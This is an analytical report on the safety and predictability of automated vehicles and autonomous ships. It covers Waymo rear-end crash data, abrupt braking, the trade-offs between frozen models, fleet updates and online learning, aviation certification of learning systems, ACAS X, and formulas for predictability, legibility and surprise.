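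| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hit another vehicle from behind* | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle hit it from behind* | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
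| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

*Two-vehicle crashes only. Source: Teoh and colleagues.

Human drivers hit another vehicle from behind at the same rate as they are hit from behind, because every rear-end crash between two of them involves one of each. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 22 crashes of each kind. Instead, they ran into the back of another vehicle twice, and other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times.

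Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit cars driven by humans. The interval for that estimate runs from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase, so the data do not rule out that Waymo had no advantage. These crashes make up a larger share of Waymo's total (20%, against 11% for human drivers) because Waymo's reduction in other kinds of crash was larger.

Waymo's own comparison covers more miles but does not separate crashes in which its car hit the vehicle in front from those in which its car was hit from behind. It uses the benchmark method from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which sorts crashes into eleven types. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver and had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than average human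 drivers would have had over the same distance. They had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 7 involving pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. These made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but would have made up only about a sixth of the human drivers'.

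*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review in the newsletter Understanding AI, found that 48 of the 78 serious crashes Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 began with another vehicle hitting a Waymo from behind. The Waymo had stopped at a stop sign or traffic light in 24 of these crashes, was moving in 13, was giving way to a pedestrian or another vehicle in six, and had stopped for a passenger in four. In the remaining crash, a fast-moving car ran into a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo.

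### Surprising braking as an explanation

If an automated car brakes for no reason that the driver behind can see, that driver will sometimes hit it. Suppose two cars travel at speed *v*, with the second *h* seconds behind the first. If the first brakes to a stop with deceleration *a* and the second can brake with deceleration *b*, the second driver must start braking within about *h* + (*v*/2)(1/*a* − 1/*b*) seconds of the first to avoid a collision.

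A driver is following another car at 30 miles per hour, 1.5 seconds behind it, and her car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the car in front brakes at 4 metres per second squared, she has about 2.1 seconds to react. If it brakes at 8, she has about 1.2 seconds. When the car in front stops for a red light, she has probably seen the light too and may already be slowing. When it stops for a plastic bag, or for nothing, she has no warning and needs more of that time to work out what is happening.

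A distracted driver can rear-end a car that did nothing surprising. Many rear-end crashes involve cars hit while waiting at a light, which is predictable behaviour, although an automated car may have surprised the driver behind by stopping for a yellow light that the driver expected it to run. Robotaxis also work on busy city streets and often pull over for passengers, so other drivers have more chances to hit them than to hit a commuter's car. On the other hand, drivers who recognise a robotaxi by its sensors may leave a larger gap, in which case the crash rate would understate how surprising its braking is.

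Teoh and colleagues provide a more direct clue. Among 53 front-to-rear crashes involving automated vehicles from all companies, the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in three, but they judged that it was, or may have been, the primary contributor in seven. So in at least four crashes it may have been mainly responsible even though it was hit from behind. Unreasonable braking is an obvious possible cause, though they don't describe those crashes individually.

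### Reports of abrupt stops

Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarises a September 2026 report by TechCrunch, which obtained injury data from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. According to TechCrunch, dozens of test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, suffered sprains, whiplash and other injuries in 2025. The most common cause was sudden braking, often because the software had detected debris that wasn't there. Zoox contractors told TechCrunch that the company's software sometimes shut down and stopped the car abruptly.

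A stop hard enough to give the person inside whiplash would leave a driver close behind very little time to react. But the injured people were testers of cars still under development, not other road users. The data are incomplete because employers have to report only some injuries, and an injury rate can't be calculated without the number of miles driven. The public service may also brake hard much less often than the test cars did.

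Engadget also cites researchers at the University of California, Irvine, who found that automated vehicles often make dangerous stops when they detect harmless objects beside the road. A following driver may see the same object and still not expect a stop. Engadget also reports that a system malfunction in Wuhan, China, left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the road. A driver who comes upon one of them may have plenty of time to stop, but a fault that stops a hundred cars at once is a different kind of risk from a hundred separate mistakes. A company's average crash rate over years of ordinary driving gives little warning of such a fault, and neither do the recalls of 2026, which followed faults that had already appeared.

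### How much of the remaining risk is surprise?

The argument against worrying about surprise is that some driverless cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, even if their driving looks odd. The evidence is good, at least for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that its cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, almost the same figure that Waymo got with a different method. Other fleets may not be as safe. Tesla's cars had more accidents than human drivers during its robotaxi rollout in Austin, according to Engadget, and few companies besides Waymo publish the mileage needed to check their crash rates.

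Part of Waymo's advantage comes from having fewer people aboard to be hurt, since nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside its car, and that crashes in which an airbag opened, which do not depend on passengers, also fell by 82%. This is a good answer to most of the objection. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that a car drives as well as a careful person.

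The figures above suggest that surprise may have contributed to roughly 5% to 30% of crashes. In the Understanding AI list, surprising braking could most plausibly have contributed to the 23 of 78 crashes (29%) with a Waymo that was moving, giving way or stopped for a passenger, though many of these were probably due to ordinary inattention. Teoh and colleagues thought that the automated vehicle was or may have been the main contributor in four to seven (8% to 14%) of the 50 front-to-rear crashes in which another vehicle did the striking. Front-to-rear crashes are about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, which gives something like 5% of the total. These calculations mix different companies, years and levels of severity, so the range is only a guide.

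Even 30% would be about 0.2 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Waymo's reduction compared with human drivers is about 3.1 per million miles. Surprise may therefore account for a substantial part of the remaining risk, though it is small compared with that reduction. Developers who want to reduce injuries further still have good reason to study it, because front-to-rear crashes are by far the largest remaining group.

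These comparisons leave out some effects of surprise. Waymo includes a crash in its comparison with human drivers only if something hit its car. If a Waymo stops suddenly and the driver behind swerves into a cyclist without touching the Waymo, the crash isn't counted. Teoh and colleagues started from a government database that includes some crashes of this kind, but the reports come from the companies, and a company may not know what happened behind its car. The comparisons also omit near misses, as well as the extra effort and lost trust that Baldvinsson measured.

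This is why the simulator findings and the crash records can both be right. The navigators in Baldvinsson's study adapted to behaviour they considered non-compliant, and drivers behind a robotaxi presumably adapt most of the time as well. Suppose a robotaxi makes one surprising stop every 10,000 miles, another car is close behind in a fifth of those cases, and one in a hundred of the drivers behind fails to stop. That would produce 0.2 crashes per million miles, close to the 0.26 that Teoh and colleagues found for all crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind. Ten times fewer surprising stops, with drivers ten times worse at recovering from them, would produce the same rate. To find out whether surprising stops are common or drivers recover from them poorly, a company would have to record every hard stop with a vehicle close behind, including the great majority that don't lead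 to a crash.

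## Choosing when the system may learn

A company that records every hard stop can use the recordings to train its software to stop less abruptly. It then has to decide when its vehicles may start behaving differently on the road. The vehicles can keep their current model, all receive a new one at the next release, or each go on learning as they drive. The choice determines how long other road users can rely on what they already know about how the vehicles behave.

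| Option | What it gains | What it costs other users | What evidence it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Test results stay valid, and people can get used to one policy | Known faults remain, and the policy falls behind changes in rules and customs | That the policy can handle the conditions it will meet throughout its service life |
| Fleet updates | A lesson from one vehicle can reach all of them, after testing | Familiar behaviour can change everywhere at once, often without notice | That each new version is safe, and which behaviour has changed |
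| Online learning | Each machine can adjust quickly to its own conditions | Machines that look identical drift apart, so experience of one is a poorer guide to another | That the learning process will not produce an unsafe policy, whatever the machine encounters |

Developers cannot rely on road mileage alone to show that frequent updates are safe. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of American drivers. Waymo's cars had driven about that far in total by June 2026, but on many versions of the software. A developer therefore has to show that evidence about the old version still applies to the new one, for instance by testing both on the same recorded scenes.

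Online learning makes even that comparison difficult. A thousand ships that each learn at sea may have a thousand different policies within a month, and a policy that an assessor tests on Friday may have changed by Monday. The evidence therefore has to cover every policy that the learning process could produce.

### When the best score comes from an odd manoeuvre

Suppose reinforcement learning deducts one point for each minute of delay and 100 points for passing within half a mile of another ship. The autonomous ship has to give way in a crossing. Passing astern of the other ship would delay it by six minutes. Speeding up and crossing ahead would delay it by only one minute and leave a gap of 0.6 miles, so training favours crossing ahead.

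In the simulator this works every time, because the other ship holds its course. At sea, the other ship's officer may slow down or turn when she sees a ship about to cross her bow, against Rule 15. If her reaction brings the ships within half a mile with probability *p*, crossing ahead has an expected score of −1 − 100*p*, which is worse than passing astern once *p* exceeds 5%. A policy trained only against ships that never react cannot learn this risk.

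Training several copies of a policy together does not solve the problem, because the copies may settle on conventions of their own. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this with a cooking game in which two players share a small kitchen. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with human partners. Agents trained with a model of human play did better with people. A kitchen game is far less dangerous than a shipping lane, but the agents trained with copies had the same problem, because they had learned to rely on a partner who behaved as they did.

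In *Hybrid Navigation Acceptability and Safety*, Clement, Dubromel and colleagues (2024) identify a related weakness in learned methods, which do not supply the meaning of the COLREGs or the ways people might break them. Their position paper, which reports no experiments, therefore proposes combining machine learning with an explicit representation of the rules. Without one, a policy may give way correctly in every familiar encounter and still have nothing that corresponds to the duty to do so.

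### Small differences in input

A policy that must pick one manoeuvre has boundaries at which its choice changes. Suppose that a ship turns whenever it estimates that it will pass within half a mile of another. It would actually pass at 0.52 miles, and its estimates have a standard error of 0.05 miles. Each estimate then has a 34% chance of triggering a turn. At a true distance of 0.6 miles, the chance would be only 2%. If the ship made ten independent estimates on its way in, at least one of them would almost certainly trigger a turn in the 0.52-mile case. (Successive radar estimates share some of their errors, so the real chance would be lower.)

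An officer may see no difference between two such encounters, yet the ship turns in one and holds its course in the other. Hand-written rules have this problem too, as Weber and colleagues found when AIM's decisions fluctuated, but a programmer can look up a written threshold and change it. In a neural network, the boundary between turning and holding course isn't written down anywhere, and it may depend on thousands of inputs together.

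In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify a picture. A network can therefore classify two scenes differently even when they look alike to a person. The researchers searched for these changes deliberately, so their result doesn't estimate how often glare or drizzle would have the same effect.

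### When everyone adapts

Training usually assumes that the rest of the world responds in a stable way, which isn't true when others are learning too. Suppose the same two ships meet head-on every day, and pass safely if both turn to starboard or both turn to port. Each learns by keeping to the side that worked last time and switching sides after a conflict.

On Monday, the northbound ship turns to starboard and the southbound ship turns to port, so they conflict. Both ships switch, so on Tuesday the northbound ship turns to port, the southbound ship turns to starboard, and they conflict again. Both then switch back, and on Wednesday they have the same conflict as on Monday. Either switch would have worked if the other ship had not changed its turn, but the ships conflict indefinitely because both make the same sensible correction at the same time.

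Now suppose that the northbound ship always turns to starboard. The ships still conflict on Monday, but the southbound ship switches, and from Tuesday onwards they pass safely. The southbound ship can learn to avoid the conflict because the northbound ship's behaviour stays the same. Which rule is fixed also matters. If the northbound ship always turned to port, the conflicts between these two ships would also end, but the southbound ship would learn a habit that is dangerous with all other ships.

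Chance can also break the cycle. Suppose that after a conflict each ship switches with probability *s*, independently of the other. The next meeting is safe if exactly one of them switches, which has probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). The average number of conflicts, counting the first, is 1/[2*s*(1 − *s*)]. That is 2 when *s* is 0.5 and about 5.6 when *s* is 0.9, and it grows without limit as *s* approaches 1. If one ship keeps to a fixed rule, the average is 1/*s*, or about 1.1 when *s* is 0.9, so having one ship keep to a fixed rule becomes more useful as *s* rises.

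A longer memory does not necessarily help. In fictitious play, one of the oldest models of learning in games, each player chooses the best response to the average of the other's past choices. *The Theory of Learning in Games* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1998) describes a coordination game in which two such players fail to coordinate in every round. Each correctly learns that the other chooses each option about half the time, but an average omits the order of the choices, so neither learns that the other is alternating.

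A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing alone, such as two approaching ships both turning to starboard. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved more generally, in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, that no continuous adjustment process reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game if each player reacts to the others' behaviour without using the others' payoffs. Road users mostly have to adjust this way, since a driver sees what others do but not how much they care about arriving on time.

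That theorem covers all possible games, and many kinds of traffic encounter are easier than the worst case. Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) showed that players who respond to random samples of recent encounters eventually settle on a convention in games like this one. The endless conflict depends on both ships changing at the same moment in exactly the same way. Real officers can also correct a bad turn halfway through an encounter, which these models leave out. But settling on a convention may take a long time, and each failure before then is a conflict between two ships.

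Similar feedback can occur between a fleet and the public. One respondent told the Department for Transport that people might drive more aggressively around automated vehicles that seemed too cautious. A company that retrained on the resulting recordings might produce a more assertive car, which would surprise drivers who had learned to cut in front of the old one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses repeated retraining on data that the previous version has influenced. Under certain mathematical conditions, the process settles if people react weakly enough to each change. For example, the changes soon become negligible if each one leads to another half its size, but they may continue indefinitely if each leads to another just as large.

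### Fixed parameters and changing behaviour

A frozen model always computes the same function, but its input can include recent events. Waymo's research model EMMA, which Hwang, Xu and colleagues described in 2024, plans a path from camera video, the car's recent movements and a route instruction. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) also uses recent images and motion, and writes a short explanation of its reasoning before it produces a path. Both can respond differently to the same current scene if the preceding seconds were different.

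Using recent context can make a car more predictable to the person it is interacting with but less predictable to someone who has just arrived. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb as a car approaches. The car may keep going if she has just stepped back to let it pass, or slow down if she has just walked up to the kerb. She knows what she did, so she can tell which response to expect. A cyclist who comes round the corner a second later cannot, because the pedestrian and the car look the same in both cases.

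Models with long memories are a harder case because they may adapt even when their parameters are frozen. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) showed that a large language model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. Similarly, a frozen driving model with hours of recent traffic in its input might leave smaller gaps in the afternoon if drivers had repeatedly cut in that morning. To the drivers around it, the effect would be much like online learning.

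Developers and assessors therefore need to know how far back the model's input reaches and what clears it, as well as whether the parameters change. A memory of a few seconds is fairly easy to test, but if it lasts all day, a tester has to consider what the vehicle encountered earlier that day.

Randomness is another source of variation. Alpamayo-R1 generates its path by diffusion, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a path. A developer can make the output repeatable by fixing those numbers, but other road users can't see them, so this doesn't help them predict the vehicle's path unless the possible paths are similar.

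### The case for adaptation

A test programme can miss rare hazards. If a hazard occurs once in 10 million miles, a programme of 5 million miles has a 61% chance of missing it. A fleet that drives 271 million miles will encounter it about 27 times. The company can apply what it learns from these encounters to every car it operates, whereas what a human driver learns mostly stays with that driver.

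Ships, weather and human behaviour can also combine in too many ways for designers to write out every response in advance. Clement and colleagues say that explicit models have proved too complicated to cover all these combinations, and suggest that deep reinforcement learning could generalise from past observations. They propose sorting historical AIS tracks into types of behaviour, matching each new ship to a type, and predicting its path with a separate model for that type. They also warn that if autonomous ships respond to the rules strictly and predictably, malicious actors could exploit this to divert them. Learning might make that harder, but only by making the ships less predictable to everyone else too.

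In bad weather, a policy that doesn't adapt is dangerous. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car's braking distance from 30 miles per hour grows from the Highway Code's typical 14 metres to about 92. A frozen model can allow for this if its training covered ice and it can recognise ice on the road. A fleet that has driven only in Phoenix is unlikely to meet either condition on its first winter morning in Denver.

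Rules and customs vary between places and change over time. Under a January 2022 change to the Highway Code, drivers should give way to pedestrians waiting to cross a road that the driver is turning into. A model frozen the year before would have become less predictable to pedestrians who had read the new rule. The Department for Transport's draft Principle 10 would require designers to take account of the territory where their vehicles operate. Any data they use from human drivers should represent drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired, undistracted and following the traffic rules. That would exclude many bad habits, but also some harmless local customs that other drivers expect.

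The most pressing reason to change a model is that it has a known fault. In December 2025, Waymo issued a software recall after its cars drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. Parents and children expect traffic to stop for a school bus, so freezing the model would have preserved dangerous and surprising behaviour. However, repairs can fail, and the Austin school district reported further violations after an earlier Waymo update meant to fix the problem.

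Nearly all of these arguments favour fleet updates over online learning. A single ship may meet a rare hazard once or not at all, so it needs the pooled experience of other ships. Laws and local customs usually change slowly enough for scheduled releases to keep up. To repair a fault, someone has to notice it, decide what the right behaviour is and check the result. A vehicle that has been passing school buses without hitting anyone may have received no signal that this was wrong.

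Online learning is easier to justify when conditions are peculiar to one machine and change between software releases. A tanker responds to its rudder differently when it is loaded, moving slowly or in shallow water. Adaptive autopilots can adjust the strength of their steering commands to suit, and Källström, Åström and colleagues described sea trials of them in *Adaptive Autopilots for Tankers* (1979). This can make a ship more predictable to officers on other ships, because they see it hold a steady course whatever it is carrying, even though the autopilot is using the rudder differently.

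Even narrow adaptation can be dangerous. In 1967, an adaptive control system on the X-15 research aircraft kept its responses too strong as the aircraft descended. The resulting oscillation contributed to the aircraft's break-up, which killed the pilot, Michael Adams. A developer who wants even one or two quantities to change in service must show how far and how fast they can change, and what happens if they stop changing when they should not.

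### What aviation authorities allow

The FAA calls for different evidence for learned systems and learning systems. After a learned system is accepted, it is monitored in service as part of the aircraft's ordinary safety programme. The manufacturer may collect flight data, retrain the model and issue a new version, but each version needs its own safety assurance. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often a manufacturer can update, and wants the effort to be proportionate to the revision. If approving a small correction took as much work as approving a new system, manufacturers would have a reason to leave known faults uncorrected.

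Nobody can qualify each version of a system that learns in flight, because its software keeps changing. The FAA says that assurance must instead cover the learning itself, and that this may require new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification. Human pilots already face recurrent checks, but their skills are unlikely to change completely between checks. Software might change a great deal in that time, so the interval between certifications would have to depend on how fast it could learn.

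In its July 2024 roadmap, the FAA called assurance methods for systems that keep learning in use "a lower priority" and expected them to remain exploratory for more than three years. It thought internationally harmonised methods for highly critical systems that finish learning before use might be possible in three to five years. The roadmap isn't a regulation, so it doesn't ban systems that learn online, but a manufacturer that wanted to certify such a system would have no settled method to follow.

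The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also focused on models trained before approval. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02, covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and includes initial objectives for unsupervised learning, but leaves reinforcement learning for later. For supervised learning in aircraft, EASA would at first accept no machine-learning component containing items at the two highest assurance levels, which apply where a failure could have the most serious effects. Its limit for unsupervised learning was stricter.

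From June to 12 August 2026, EASA (2026) consulted on Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and applications where the human user may be remote or absent. A developer can do all the training in a simulator and freeze the result, so including reinforcement learning does not necessarily mean that an aircraft may learn in flight. Separately, EASA published proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. EASA says they respond to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes them as the first step in a longer rulemaking task.

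EASA (2026) set out its current position in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It notes that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and to changes in operating context or data quality. It asks for performance monitoring, evidence that the system works within a declared operational domain, and configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use. The paper does not mention online learning, but these demands would be hard to reconcile with it, because an aircraft whose model changed on every flight would have no settled version to track.

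Both authorities focus mainly on the manufacturer's evidence of safety, but their preference for approved versions also helps other pilots. If a policy doesn't change between releases, a published description of it can stay accurate, and pilots' experience of one aircraft applies to others running the same version.

### Computing the policy in advance

Aviation already has a precedent for computing a policy and then keeping it unchanged. ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system involved in the Überlingen accident. Engineers wrote rules for TCAS and revised them against particular scenarios. For ACAS X, they specified what they wanted to avoid and had a computer work out the best advisory for each situation. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe the method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*.

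The engineers begin with a probabilistic model of how two aircraft may move over the next few seconds, including how pilots respond to advisories. They then assign costs. A near collision costs a great deal, an alert costs a little, and reversing an earlier advisory costs more than leaving it alone. The computer works backwards from the moment when the aircraft would be closest. For each situation *s* and advisory *a*, it calculates

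*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) min *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Here *c* is the immediate cost and *P* is the probability of each next situation *s′*. The minimum is over the advisories *a′* available in that situation, so *Q* is the total expected cost if the system makes the best choice at every later step. The results go into a table. In flight, the equipment estimates the situation from its sensors, looks up the costs and selects the advisory with the lowest cost, without changing the table.

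Suppose, with made-up figures, that a near collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01. If the risk of a near collision is 0.5% without an alert and 0.1% with one, the expected penalty is 0.005 for staying silent and 0.011 for alerting, so the equipment stays silent. If the risks rise to 3% and 0.3%, the expected penalties are 0.03 and 0.013, so it alerts. The engineers never write an explicit alerting threshold, because it follows from the penalties and the model.

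This kind of optimisation can also produce advice that pilots find odd or unnecessary, so the developers adjusted the system before finalising the table. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance*, describe repeated rounds of simulation and tuning that measured acceptability to pilots as well as safety. Although ACAS X uses a new method to choose its advice, it keeps the familiar types of advisory, so a pilot who hears "climb" does the same thing as before. It can also coordinate with aircraft that still carry TCAS.

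A fixed table also gives reviewers something definite to check. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin et al., 2015) derives mathematical conditions under which an advisory is safe, given stated assumptions. It compares those conditions with a version of ACAS X then in development and reports cases where the system's advice conflicted with them. If the system learned online, such a finding might be out of date before anyone could act on it.

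The FAA says ACAS X uses risk models developed through machine learning. That description is loose, because the logic in the 2012 paper comes from a model and penalties that engineers wrote down. ACAS X is therefore good evidence that authorities can accept an optimised policy, but weaker evidence that they can accept neural networks trained on recordings of traffic.

Few problems on the road are small enough to treat the same way. The basic vertical table uses five variables: the difference in height, the two vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the current advisory. With 30 values for each, a table would have about 24 million entries. Adding five variables for one more road user would raise that to about 590 trillion. A driving policy therefore normally has to be a neural network. A developer can also freeze a network, but cannot check it entry by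 entry.

### Different timing for different parts

A developer can choose different options for different functions of the same machine. An autonomous ship should always turn to the same side when it meets another ship head-on, unless the COLREGs change, because officers on other ships rely on it and the two-ship example shows what can happen when both ships adjust. Its skill at recognising small boats in bad light can improve with each fleet update. Its estimate of how quickly it turns with its current cargo can change during the voyage, within limits that the developer has tested.

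These parts affect one another, so the separation has to be checked by looking at how the ship moves. Suppose an update lets the ship recognise fishing boats two miles earlier. Its rule for giving way has not changed, but it now starts turning two miles earlier, and officers who know the ship will notice. The developer could keep the old timing until there is a reason to change it, or adopt the earlier turn and tell local mariners. Either way, someone has to compare the ship's tracks before and after the update, even if only the camera software learned.

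## Measuring predictability

An assessor can compare a ship's tracks from before and after an update and see, for example, that it now turns two miles earlier. But the assessor can't tell from the tracks alone whether an officer nearby would have foreseen the turn. That requires comparing what the ship did with a forecast of what it would do. The main measures of predictability differ in where that forecast comes from.

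| Measure | Source of the forecast | What the assessor needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability and legibility scores | A formula for how an efficient machine would move | A list of possible goals and a cost for every path | Scores from 0 to 1 |
| Distance from human trajectories | What people did in similar situations | Recordings of human traffic | Metres |
| Forecast error | A model trained to predict traffic | The model and the machine's track | Metres or bits |
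| Human forecasts | People who watch a scene up to a chosen moment | Recorded scenes and participants | Bits |

### Formulas for predictability and legibility

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) proposes mathematical models of predictability, which applies when an observer knows the robot's goal, and legibility, which applies when the observer has to infer it. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives the full formulas.

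Let *C*[ξ] be the cost of a path ξ, a number for how inefficient the path looks to the observer. The simplest choice is its length. Then

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−*C*[ξ])

so the cheapest path to the known goal scores highest. For legibility, let *V*(*Q*, *G*) be the cost of the cheapest path from point *Q* to goal *G*, and let *P*(*G*) be how likely the observer thought *G* was at the outset. When the robot has moved from its start *S* to *Q*, the observer gives each goal a probability

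*P*(*G* | *S*→*Q*) ∝ *P*(*G*) exp[*V*(*S*, *G*) − *V*(*Q*, *G*)]

In other words, the observer favours the goal towards which the robot has made the most progress. Legibility is the average probability of the true goal, *G*₀, over the whole movement:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ *P*(*G*₀ | *S*→ξ(*t*)) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *f*(*t*) makes early moments count more. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest *T* − *t*, where *T* is the duration. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) also want to emphasise the early steps, but their example, *f*(*t*) = *t*, would emphasise the end. Comparing published scores therefore requires checking which weight was used.

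Suppose an autonomous ferry starts 1,000 metres south of a straight shore, on the midline between two jetties 200 metres apart, and is bound for the eastern jetty. Let the cost function be path length in hundreds of metres, and suppose an observer initially thinks the jetties equally likely. If the ferry heads straight for its jetty, the observer gives the correct jetty a probability of 52% when the ferry is a quarter of the way to the shore and 55% when it is halfway. If the ferry steers for a point 300 metres east of the midline and then turns back towards the jetty, those figures rise to 60% and 73%. But this route is about 117 metres longer, so its predictability score is less than a third of the direct route's. A passenger waiting on the eastern jetty expects the direct route, but a kayaker between the jetties could infer more about the ferry's destination from the detour.

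The result depends on the unit of distance, which here is hundreds of metres. With single metres, the formula would make the observer almost certain of the direct ferry's destination by the halfway point. An assessor therefore has to fit the scale to how quickly real observers become sure of a destination.

The two scores don't always conflict. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) gives the example of a corridor, where the efficient path towards one end leads away from the other and is therefore also the most legible. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues call a scene ambiguous if, along the efficient path, the true goal's probability exceeds another goal's by less than a chosen threshold. In traffic, the goals can be manoeuvres instead of places. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes earlier work that treats passing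 to the left and to the right of an oncoming pedestrian as separate goals.

### Do the formulas match what people expect?

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the formulas on 432 people online. Their videos showed a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects close together. HERB's direct reach scored 0.54 for predictability and 0.63 for legibility, while a reach that curved away from the wrong object scored 0.42 and 0.67.

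Some participants drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated how well it matched. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. The direct paths matched expectations better, by an average of 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The curved paths did better on a score that combined how quickly and how accurately participants guessed the goal (6.75 against 5.73, where random guessing would give 2.5). Both differences were in the direction the formulas predicted, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in each score.

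The predictability formula failed for HERB. People found its curved reach at least as expected as its direct one. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, all five imagined different paths. One thought its hand was too big and would knock over the other object, and another expected the arm to move one joint at a time. To use the formula, an assessor must know which path looks efficient to the observer, but these observers disagreed. An officer who meets a new type of vessel may have no clearer idea of how it should move than these people had of HERB. *SLOT-V* (2022) proposes learning observer models from data instead of building them by hand, as earlier researchers had done.

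The legibility formula also fails for very strange paths. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that in some scenes a planner can keep raising the score by widening the detour. People who saw such paths became less confident about what the robot's goal was once the exaggeration passed a certain point. People watching the ferry might similarly conclude that its steering had failed.

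### Calculating surprise

The surprise of an action is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability an observer gave it beforehand. An action with a probability of one half has a surprise of one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds one bit.

Suppose a pedestrian waiting to cross expects a vehicle to yield with probability 0.80, slow down without yielding with probability 0.15 and accelerate with probability 0.05. At first these probabilities are correct. Then an update changes the vehicle's behaviour, but the pedestrian doesn't know and keeps the same forecast.

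| Action | Pedestrian's forecast | Surprise (bits) | True frequency before update | True frequency after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Slow | 0.15 | 2.74 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Accelerate | 0.05 | 4.32 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| **Mean surprise (bits)** | | | **0.88** | **2.0** |

The mean is the sum of the actions' surprises, each multiplied by that action's true frequency. After the update, acceleration accounts for 1.3 of the 2.0 bits.

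Only 0.52 bits of the mean after the update (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) come from the pedestrian's outdated forecast. The vehicle's behaviour has also become more varied, so someone who had learned the new frequencies exactly would still average 1.49 bits (the entropy). Telling people about the update could remove at most the 0.52 bits. To reduce the rest, the developer would have to make the vehicle's behaviour more consistent or give people clearer cues about what it will do.

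If an update made the vehicle accelerate every time, its behaviour would average 4.32 bits of surprise for this pedestrian and zero for someone who had learned the new behaviour. The vehicle would be very dangerous in the first week, even though people could eventually predict it perfectly.

### Comparing the machine with human traffic

An assessor who has no forecasts from pedestrians can start with recordings of human drivers. The usual measure is average displacement error, the mean distance between two trajectories at matching times:

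ADE = (1/*T*) Σ ‖*x*(*t*) − *y*(*t*)‖

Here *x*(*t*) and *y*(*t*) are the positions of the automated car and the human-driven car at each of *T* moments. Final displacement error is the distance between the two cars' final positions. Scarì and colleagues list both measures as ways to judge how closely an automated car's movement resembles a person's. They also list dynamic time warping, which aligns the timing of the two trajectories before comparing them.

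These measures can give very different results for the same trip. If a car follows a typical path at 30 miles per hour but runs one second late, its average displacement error is about 13 metres, while its time-warping distance is close to zero. That second matters a great deal to a pedestrian waiting to see whether the car will brake, but not when the car is approaching an empty junction.

Averaging the human paths can also produce a path that no driver takes. If half of drivers pass a traffic island on the left and half on the right, their average path goes straight over it. A car that passed on either side would score badly, even though many people drive that way. The assessor should compare the car with the nearest common path, or with the whole range of paths and how often people take each.

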